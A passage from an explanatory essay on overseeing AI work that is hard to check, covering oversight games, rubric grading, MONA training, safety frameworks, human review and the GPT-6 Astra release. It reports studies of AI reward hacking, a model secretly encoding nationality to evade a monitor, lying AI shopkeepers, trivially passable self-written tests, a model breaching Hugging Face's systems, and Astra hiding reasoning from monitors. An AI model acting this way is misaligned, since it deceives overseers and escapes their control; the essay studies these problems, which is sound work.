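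These figures already account for supervision in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so this helps only if the overseer has a built-in advantage. Suppose a game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. The overseer would win 50% of the time against a system 400 points stronger. With one intermediate model halfway between them, each stage would succeed 76% of the time and both would succeed 58% of the time. Without the built-in advantage, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%.

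The games are much simpler than real oversight. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, the escapes took place only in a story, and the models were told to deceive rather than having learned to. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often oversight of a real system would fail. But they do show that the outcome depends heavily on the task, so a company would need to measure each kind of oversight separately.

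### Grading by rubric

Developers can also use rubrics to train models on open-ended work. A person or a model writes the criteria for each task and gives each one a weight. A grading model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where *w* is the weight of criterion *k*, and *s* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. A rubric for the Brazil memo might give three points for estimating demand from a named source, two for listing the main rivals and their prices, and one for saying what would make the advice wrong. A memo that did only the first two would score 5/6. As *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out, a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion that a program can check.

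The grader may be too generous. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini. Three much stronger models then checked the criteria that the weak grader had newly marked as met. On the medical questions, all three rejected 39% of these marks early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

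Both graders made the same kinds of mistake. Most often, they accepted an answer that met only half of a criterion, such as a memo that listed rivals but not their prices. They also gave credit for points that an answer only implied, or for discussing the right subject without making the required point. A better grader made far fewer of these mistakes but cost much more to run.

Better grading did not make up for what the rubrics left out. Strong models that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but strong models that judged the answers as a whole preferred those from before training. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, so the model learned to cover more points, but its answers became less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

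Developers can try to close these gaps. *Rubric Dropout* removes some criteria at random at each step of training, so that the model never trains against the same list twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faults in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires no second grader. They compared how likely the model was to give the same answers with and without being shown the rubric. When the two likelihoods stopped converging, the model had usually stopped improving, even though its reward was still rising. None of these methods can reward a quality that nobody thought to include in the rubric, and such qualities are often what make a memo excellent rather than just thorough.

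### Approving one step at a time

Some plans for cheating take several steps, each of which looks harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), that removes the reward for such plans even when nobody notices them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score for an action includes the rewards that follow later. In MONA, it includes only the immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be:

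$$\text{score} = r_{\text{now}} + r_{\text{approval}}$$

An AI shopkeeper like the ones that lied to suppliers might make $30 of profit next month from an honest email and $50 from a misleading one. Ordinary training on profit favours the misleading email. In MONA, next month's profit doesn't count. The overseer reads both emails and gives a higher mark to the honest one, so the model learns to write honest emails.

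Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings where they knew how the model could cheat. In one, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but so simple that almost any program would pass them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In another setting, a model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the ordinary model learned to signal it secretly. It described the same finances in gloomier terms for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then refused the English applicant's loan. The MONA model didn't do this, and scored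 about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. The third setting was a simple grid in which a model could block a camera to collect a reward twice, and MONA prevented that too.

With MONA, the overseer has to judge each step before seeing how it turns out. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that followed, the hidden signals came back. MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that recognises the tests. For those, the overseer still needs a critic or some other help.

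MONA's drawback is that it keeps a model from finding plans that no overseer would have approved. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A model that learned from experts' approval would probably not have found it. Such a model would probably also miss a business plan that looked foolish but would have made a fortune. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because those systems can do only limited harm and monitoring still works. They expect MONA to become worthwhile when AI can devise plans that people can't evaluate.

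If Barnett and Gillen are right that the most ambitious science needs strategies nobody can foresee, using MONA would sacrifice much of what would make AI valuable for that science. But an overseer can approve an experiment without knowing what it will find, so requiring approval might rule out fewer discoveries than it seems to. The effect on research would depend on whether good ideas look promising at each step or only at the end.

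### Relying on generalisation

Developers could avoid most of these drawbacks by training a model on work that people can check and relying on its learning to carry over to work they can't. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei's suggestion that training on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will make learning carry over in this way.

The quality of AI writing doesn't show that training on mathematics and code carried over to writing. No program can score an essay, but Bowkis and colleagues observe that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train models on it directly.

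A model trained with an exact check may also do worse on new problems than on those it practised, even when they are of the same kind. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, training against the right answers produced a larger gap between rewards on practised and unfamiliar problems than training with an AI judge did. The researchers don't know why. Training against the right answers still gave the best results overall.

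Anthropic has found that training Claude to behave well sometimes generalises to new situations and sometimes doesn't. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost entirely stopped misbehaving in a test where they faced fictional dilemmas of their own. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the test score but didn't improve behaviour in separate audits.

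Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow situations. This fits the May results, in which the most direct training carried over worst. Teaching reasons may work better than teaching examples, but Lindsey's remark suggests that Anthropic hasn't found a reliable way to make good behaviour carry over to new situations.

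Both findings also concern behaviour that Anthropic could measure, so they don't show that a model trained on checkable work would give good advice about Brazil or judge correctly whether a more capable model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because developers can't confirm that a skill has carried over to a task unless they can evaluate the model's work on that task. Developers would need either a theory that predicts when skills carry over or a method, such as debate, that lets them check at least some of the harder work.

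Researchers can test these methods on work that experts can judge but novices can't. For example, they could train a model using only medical cases that first-year students can grade, then have specialists grade its answers to much harder cases. The students could also try to judge the answers to those harder cases with the help of critics or a debate. The specialists would know which approach had worked, but nobody could yet repeat the comparison on problems too hard for the specialists.

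## Which AI capabilities to develop first

Debate and AI critics are still mostly experiments, while people already act on AI's advice about their health, careers and marriages. If good ways to check this advice arrive years after people come to depend on it, they may come too late to prevent the worst mistakes. Donors, governments and AI companies could try to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

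### Changing the order of technologies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban is enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but not for a weapon that copies itself in the wild, where one breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and therefore which comes first. Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. In biotechnology, for instance, he would promote vaccines and delay biological weapons.

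Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, in *Differential technology development* (2022), turned this into a principle for research funding and regulation. They recommend advancing three kinds of technology, for which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a later chapter by one of the co-authors, gives examples:

- Safety technologies change the risky technology itself. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons, for example, make misuse harder.
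- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology alone and limit the harm it does. A vaccine doesn't change a virus.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a technology reduces a risk directly and people can judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial standards. It works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict, and AI is about as general-purpose as a technology can be. The strategy also depends on people being able to check results, which is easier for a vaccine than for an AI with better judgment.

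People can also misjudge which technologies are dangerous. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military use for it. American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

### Whether the market would build it anyway

An effort to speed up a protective technology makes a difference only if the market wouldn't have delivered it just as soon. Suppose the technology would arrive *G* months after the danger it protects against. If an effort brings the technology forward by *a* months but also brings the danger forward by *b* months, the remaining gap is

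$$G - (a - b)$$

A negative gap means that the protection comes first.

For example, a tool that catches sabotage in AI safety research might arrive in 30 months, and an AI capable of such sabotage in 24, so *G* is 6. If a project brought the tool forward by nine months and the AI by two, the tool would arrive first, in month 21, and the AI in month 22. But if companies would have done most of that work anyway, the project might bring the tool forward by only one month while still bringing the AI forward by two. The gap would then grow to seven months, and the project would have done harm.

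Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that outsiders may be able to speed up the most lucrative applications by only a few weeks or months, but less profitable ones by many months or even years. Its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) list three reasons such an effort may achieve little: companies may have already taken the best opportunities, they may spend less once someone else is paying, or later AI may make the same work trivially cheap. Even a brief speed-up can matter, though, if it comes at a critical time.

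Speeding up development also requires less agreement than slowing it down. If each of ten donors has an independent 30% chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one will fund it is 97%. If each of ten companies has an independent 90% chance of holding back a dangerous product, the chance that all ten will do so is only 35%.

### What each version of the claim implies

If valuable uses of AI are usually hard to check, competition will push companies into uses that people can't oversee well. A company that waits for good ways to check strategic advice before selling it will lose customers to one that doesn't, and the measurability gap that Catalini and colleagues describe will widen. Protective tools would have to be developed early, but the market would supply too few of them wherever someone other than the company bears the losses.

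If more valuable uses of AI aren't generally harder to check, society can have much of the benefit early at low risk. Companies could concentrate on software, mathematics and forecasting, and restricting AI agents that plan far ahead would sacrifice relatively little of that benefit. The wage data fit this possibility better, since the occupations where language models could help a lot but are hard to train account for only about 7% of pay. But this may not last, because if the residue version of the claim is right, AI will make checkable work cheap and companies will then look for profits in work that is hard to check.

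If the necessity version is true, delaying AI that is hard to oversee also delays the most ambitious scientific results. The danger version gives a reason to build checks and defences early, regardless of which capabilities are most valuable.

The table compares four proposals for what to build first.

| What to build first | How it would reduce risk | Who might pay for it anyway | Main objection |
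|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for checking AI's work | People catch bad work before they act on it | AI companies, for the work they sell | A good check is also a good training signal |
| AI that reasons better about hard-to-check questions | Safety researchers and officials make fewer serious mistakes | Firms that want better forecasts and strategy | It also helps people with harmful plans |
| AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals | The AI has no goal that people might obstruct | Some researchers, and owners of agents that need monitoring | Most buyers want AI that gets things done |
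| Defensive technologies | Attacks and accidents do less damage | Firms and governments that would bear the losses | Many defensive tools also help attackers |

### Tools for checking AI's work

These tools should arguably come first because almost everything else people want from AI is safer if they can tell good AI work from bad. Carlsmith treats the ability to evaluate AI's research as one of the main conditions for automating alignment research safely. The safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe also depend on judgments that people currently make badly.

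AI companies will pay for some of these tools themselves, because a critic that finds bugs makes a coding product better. They have less reason to pay for a tool that shows whether advice harmed the user's sister, or whether a safety assessment is too optimistic. In his April 2026 account for Redwood Research, Greenblatt was somewhat sceptical that commercial incentives alone would fix misleading AI work where such work is hard to measure.

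So far, researchers have built the fewest checks for the areas that need new ones most. Proof checkers are the most advanced tools, and researchers have tested critics and debate mainly on mathematics, programming and questions with known answers.

The objection that a good check is also a good training signal follows from verifier's law. Any reliable way to score business strategy can also be used to train AI to be good at it. Forethought recommends building better measures partly because developers improve what they can score. The online forum version, *AI tools for existential security*, adds in a footnote that an ideal measure would improve AI at the intended task without improving it much at others.

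This objection makes *b* larger, but it isn't decisive. When developers train a capability with a new check, they get the capability and a way to check it at the same time, which is better than getting the check years later. The check becomes less reliable if the model learns to exploit the check's mistakes during training, as happened with the weaker judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Developers would therefore need to reserve some checks for testing only.

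### Better reasoning for safety and public decisions

Forethought favors speeding up AI tools that help society deal with its most serious risks. Forecasting and fact-checking tools could help people see problems coming. Negotiation tools could help rival companies or countries agree to slow down, and AI inspectors could confirm, without leaking either side's secrets, that both were honoring the agreement. Other tools would address a specific danger directly, such as by automating alignment research or detecting the spread of new viruses. People could speed up the development of these tools by collecting material for AI to learn from, such as records of past mistakes, or researchers' working notes as well as their finished papers. Forethought thinks that perhaps 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on this work.

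Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) gives a more urgent reason to improve AI's judgment early. Greenblatt expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, because those who don't will find it hard to compete. Eventually AI may do virtually all safety research and choose the strategy. Greenblatt would prefer to hand this work to the least capable AI that can do it well, since such a system is less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee. But if AI becomes excellent at programming long before it can handle messy, confusing questions, people will have to wait for a more capable and more dangerous system. Improving AI's judgment early would shorten that wait. Greenblatt also says handing over in a rush would be hugely risky and gaining more time for safety work would be much better.

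The current trend seems to be the opposite. In April, Greenblatt's impression was that on hard-to-check tasks, AI's ability to make its work look good was improving faster than the work itself. This slows safety research more than it slows capabilities research, which is easier to measure.

A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay objected that companies will build most forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, because politicians want to know which policies will be popular and firms want better terms when they merge. The commenter thought that closer to 5% than 30% of people who work on existential risk should focus on speeding up protective AI applications of any kind. Most of that effort, in the commenter's view, should go into automating research on AI safety, governance and strategy, which companies have less incentive to do. One of the essay's authors replied that forecasting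 and negotiation tools may not be among the most profitable, that even a short speed-up could matter, and that companies have an obvious interest in safety research too.

Forecasting supports the reader's view. Start-ups are already competing to build AI forecasters, and two AI systems beat every human in the Metaculus Cup, so donors can probably add little. Demand for other kinds of judgment may be weaker. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* notes that the most popular public thinkers are arguably better at marketing than at research, and that organisations often ignore good forecasts. This leaves a gap for donors but also limits what they can achieve, because people who won't pay for good advice may not follow it either.

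### Whether better judgment is dangerous

An AI that can find flaws in a government's pandemic plan could also find them for an attacker, and one that can plan a safe path for AI development could also plan a coup. Forethought accepts that some coordination tools could help a small group gain and keep power. Tools that let people make binding commitments could also start a race to make credible threats. And if the AI were scheming, better judgment would make it harder to stop.

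*6 (Potential) Misconceptions* replies that people already rely on human strategists, who are biased and often wrong. An AI adviser twice as effective as the best of them, and more honest, would leave people better off and could help them decide whether to build anything stronger. It could identify the most important safety research even if it couldn't do that research itself. The essay also suggests that people may have little choice, since they may need much better judgment to avoid disaster as AI radically changes the world.

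Which side is right depends partly on whether the danger comes more from mistakes or from malice. Suppose there is a 10% chance that well-meaning people will cause a catastrophe by mistake and a 2% chance that someone will cause one on purpose. If better AI judgment prevents a quarter of the mistakes but makes deliberate harm 50% more likely, the total risk falls from 12% to 10.5%. If the two starting chances are swapped, the total rises to 16.5%. Most people who build AI presumably don't want a catastrophe, which favours the reply, but nobody has measured how much better AI judgment would change either risk.

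Developers can reduce the risk of misuse by choosing which kinds of judgment to work on. A terrorist would gain little from an AI that is good at spotting hidden assumptions in a safety assessment, but almost anyone could use one that is good at persuading officials. Developers can also control who gets the most capable systems, although this gives those people an advantage over everyone else.

They also need to know whether judgment has improved. Greenblatt suggests asking an AI to reproduce research groups' unpublished findings, because it can't have learned the answers in training. He also suggests testing whether a model can work out how to forecast well without having been trained to forecast. He thinks the main difficulty is that, in some fields, people would need months or years to check a project that would take people years to do.

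Apart from forecasting systems, the examples of what people have built are modest. The essay's author has worked on Squiggle AI, a tool for analysing decisions, and a co-author of Forethought's proposal helped run a competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. *Expanding EA's AI builder community* describes an organiser's work with people in the effective altruism movement who build AI tools.

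### AI that explains without pursuing goals

*Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes developing a substitute for AI agents, because it warns that current agents are rapidly getting better at deception, persuasion and long-term planning. The substitute, called "Scientist AI", would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track the uncertainty in their results.

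Uncertainty matters because the most likely theory may miss a serious danger. Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to switch off a computer log that seems useless. The Scientist AI gives a 95% probability to the theory that nothing uses the log, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. It gives 5% to the theory that a security alarm depends on the log, in which case the chance is 40%. The overall chance of harm is

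$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.40 \approx 2.1\%$$

A system that relied only on the likelier theory would put the risk at 0.1%, about 20 times too low.

A firm that needs its log files tidied, however, will want an agent to do the job rather than an estimate of the risks. Someone could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by adding a loop and some tools, as Backlund and Petersson did with ordinary language models. Agents are worth more to most buyers, so the owners of a Scientist AI would have a reason to do this, and it would remain a safe substitute only as long as they didn't.

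Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, offers a partial answer by proposing Scientist AI as a monitor and guardrail for agents. Buyers would keep their agents, and Scientist AI could block any action whose estimated risk exceeded a set limit. With a limit of 1%, it would stop an agent from switching off the log. This would slow the agents somewhat. If the guardrail wrongly stopped 1% of actions, an agent that took 2,000 actions would have to wait for a person about 20 times.

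People would also have to trust the guardrail's estimates. They could score its predictions of common accidents like other forecasts, but they would have few or no catastrophes to test it on.

A new kind of AI must also compete with the kind the richest companies already use. Forethought warns that this can be very expensive, and suggests that the realistic aim may be to invest enough early on to give a promising alternative a chance. Greenblatt thinks systems with explicit guarantees about how they form theories and make decisions are unlikely to be a good approach. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors, far less than the budgets of the leading AI companies.

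### Defensive technologies

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, favours speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this approach d/acc, in which the "d" stands for defensive, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. Forethought describes its proposal as a related idea that focuses on AI and on the worst risks.

Much defensive work is fairly easy to check, so people can use AI for it without relying on AI's judgment. Cryptographers can try to break a new encryption method, and doctors can run a trial of a new vaccine, whether a person or an AI designed it. This makes defence a good place to start if more valuable uses of AI aren't generally harder to check. If they are, defence is still useful because it limits the damage when an AI system that people can't oversee goes wrong.

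Encryption is one of Sandberg's clearest examples. Powerful quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to replace it before those computers arrive. The threat is specific, the new encryption methods address it directly, and anyone with secrets has a reason to pay for them.

Markets provide less of a good when its benefits go to everyone. Bostrom calls reducing existential risks a global public good, so each country gains from the others' efforts and may leave them to pay. Governments have funded some such work, including Safe Genes, a US military research programme on controlling and reversing gene editing. Early funding can also lower later prices. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. A defence that follows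 a similar curve would get much cheaper once someone had paid for the early versions.

Some defensive tools help attackers just as much. An AI that finds security flaws can help a company fix them or a criminal exploit them. Bostrom considers a development neutral for security if it strengthens both sides equally. Defences also don't improve the AI's own work. Secure computers might prevent an AI from escaping, but they wouldn't show whether its advice about Brazil was good.

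The people who are supposed to use a defence must also adopt it. The United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks in the 1960s, but the military resented them and took many years to put them into full use. According to Sandberg, it may even have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

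## How AI companies decide what to release and for which uses

AI companies have a lot of influence over whether anyone checks an AI's work, because they choose which models to release, which uses to forbid and when a person must review the result. They release general-purpose models that offer both coding help and marriage advice, even though people can oversee the coding help much better. They add safeguards mainly when a model could help cause a catastrophe.

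### What triggers the safeguards

The leading developers publish frameworks listing the dangers that require extra protection. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What triggers extra safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with making known chemical or biological weapons; help with inventing new ones; AI that could commit sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research |
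| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; early signs that a model could evade human control |

None of the three companies treats the difficulty of checking ordinary work as a trigger. OpenAI's framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, which excludes damage that builds up slowly, such as flattery that makes many users a little worse at handling quarrels.

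Under OpenAI's framework, a danger can get fewer safeguards because it is hard to measure. The company fully tracks a danger only if it can build tests that measure it closely. It put long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, in a lesser category for further research. That category can still add requirements, since a model that is dangerous in another way may need a report on its possible misalignment.

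OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, saying it didn't meet the criteria. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the earlier version had described a critical level at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 on complying with Californian and European law, does cover harmful manipulation and loss of control.

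Anthropic has the same measurement problem. Its threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests only AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Even for AI research, Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by each much more capable model, even if the model had not crossed the threshold. This is sensible because the precaution no longer depends on the result of a weak test.

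Anthropic's sabotage threshold comes closest to a rule based on oversight. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive systems, so it depends on how people use a model as well as what the model can do.

OpenAI increased its oversight of model development after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models and a new monitoring system. Automated monitors now cover all training and testing in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers.

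Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations began evaluating its models and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, goes further by proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. All of these measures concern whether people can control how a model behaves, so a model could pass every check and still give bad advice about, for example, Brazil.

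### Rules for law, medicine, hiring and finance

Companies set rules for ordinary uses in separate usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as revised in September 2025, applies extra requirements to businesses that use AI to offer consumers advice or decisions in areas including law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the business must disclose that it uses AI. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. They also forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as hiring, credit and insurance without human review.

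These rules sort uses by how much a mistake could hurt someone, which only partly matches how hard the work is to check. A payroll error can leave a family unable to pay its rent, but a clerk can find it in minutes. The advice given to the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner gets no professional review, although it is hard to tell whether the advice was good. Anthropic's rules also don't apply when a firm uses Claude for its own internal work, so the directors can get their memos about Brazil without a professional reviewing them.

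Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, override their output and stop them. Under the Act as passed in 2024, this requirement was to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The member states and the European Parliament backed those dates in 2026.

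### How well human review works

Usage rules and Article 14 are both based on the assumption that human review improves AI's work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Adding a person helped when people were better at the task than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. The losses came mainly from tasks in which people had to make a decision, and results were better when they had to create something.

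A little arithmetic shows how a reviewer can make things worse. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but also spoils a share *f* of its right answers. Review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a f$$

As an AI becomes more accurate, a reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from improving its results to making them worse. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half its mistakes adds 5 percentage points. But if the reviewer also overrules one right answer in ten, that subtracts 9 points, and accuracy falls to 86%. The reviewer lowers accuracy overall if they overrule more than 5.6% of the right answers. If the AI is right 99% of the time and the reviewer still corrects half its mistakes, that limit falls to 0.5%.

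A reviewer can be useful without improving overall accuracy, though. One who needlessly delays ten loans but stops one large fraud may be well worth paying. Most of the experiments also predate current AI, and few resembled watching for a rare disaster.

Training reviewers may not be enough to keep AI errors from affecting their judgment. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave AI suggestions for six written cases to 44 doctors who had all taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those who received only sound suggestions.

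Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28% of the time before the introduction and 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so something else may have caused the drop, but the result fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that automation erodes the experience people need for checking.

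In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies assign to them. Green also argued that requiring oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable and lets agencies blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its form of oversight works. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make oversight possible, which is a weaker requirement than showing that reviewers catch mistakes.

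### How closely people watch agents

An agent's only reviewer is usually its user. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

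Experienced users seem to stop approving every step and instead watch for problems, which may be a better use of their attention. These figures don't show how many mistakes these users miss. Programmers can also run tests afterwards, so the same habits would be riskier in work that can't be tested this way.

### What OpenAI tested before releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards.

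OpenAI then released Astra with restrictions. At launch, it helps defenders review and patch code but refuses to write working exploits. Automated monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. Large organisations get access only after an administrator turns it on. The claims in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, are supported by very different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence | Who or what judges it |
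|---|---|---|
| It can exploit software flaws | 100% on an established test, 39% on flaws from the previous three months | A program, by seeing whether the exploit works |
| It can find new mathematics | A proof that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart (the previous record was 240) | Anyone who can check the proof |
| It stays within its authorised limits | Overstepped in 0% of attempts, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Records of what the model did |
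| It answers medical questions well | 63.4% on a health benchmark, against 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Another AI model |
| It handles legal work like a discerning lawyer | A quotation from a legal AI company | A customer |
| It makes the right call when instructions are unclear | Selected examples | The reader |

The evidence gets weaker as the work gets harder to check, and even the strong results need careful interpretation. Astra's score fell from perfect on old flaws to 39% on recent ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI ran the test on recent flaws because the older ones might have been in the models' training data.

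A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model never oversteps in 300 attempts, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar jobs would include about 10,000 violations.

OpenAI offers less evidence about long and open-ended work. It describes how Astra keeps searchable notes during long coding sessions and keeps track of the original request when a user adds new ones. If a user doesn't answer a question, Astra proceeds on sensible assumptions but waits when the decision is consequential. The model therefore determines which decisions need a person, and this is hard to check. OpenAI calls Astra a "step change in professional work", but Epoch AI found that it met only 65% of the criteria on Epoch's own tasks.

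Astra is also harder to oversee by one of OpenAI's measures. When testers told it to evade monitoring, its written reasoning revealed less than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. OpenAI says it takes this decline seriously, and that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks. OpenAI still released Astra. It restricted what users could do because of the model's cyberattack skill, but responded to the decline in monitoring by promising more research.

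### Releasing checkable uses first

A company could first release AI for uses where people can check its work, such as coding, mathematics and short-term forecasting, and hold back strategy and personal advice until methods for checking them improve.

Astra shows the main flaw in a policy of releasing checkable uses first. Writing an exploit is one of the easiest tasks to check, because the attack either works or fails. By verifier's law, it should also be easy to train a model to do. A company that followed this policy would therefore release some of the most dangerous uses first, so it would also need the existing rules on dangerous capabilities.

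It's also difficult to separate the uses of a general-purpose model. Anthropic found that about 6% of conversations with Claude asked for personal guidance. A filter that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would block about 10% of all conversations, and nearly half of those blocked would be harmless requests for something else. Customers would notice, and they could easily switch to a rival with no filter. Some people with no other source of advice would also lose help that might have been good.

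A narrower version is more practical. A company could keep offering general conversation but delay products built for a hard-to-check purpose, such as an AI marriage counsellor, until trials with proper comparison groups show a benefit. It would still lose sales to competitors that don't wait, but only in the market for those products.

### Releasing widely and learning from failures

Companies can instead release a model to everyone and fix what goes wrong. Commercial pressure mostly favours this, since early release brings in revenue and users. Early release also reveals faults that testers miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers evidently hadn't expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns.

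This kind of learning requires failures that people can detect, as the essay's account of a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows. The tool looked accurate in the developer's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so its accuracy in validation came partly from cases that doctors already suspected. Hospitals could discover the failure because patients with sepsis soon become visibly ill.

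Releasing a model and fixing problems as they appear works poorly when the model gives bad advice about a marriage or a new market, because the harm may appear only after the company has replaced the model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days only because the flattery was blatant. This approach is also reckless where a single incident could do irreversible damage.

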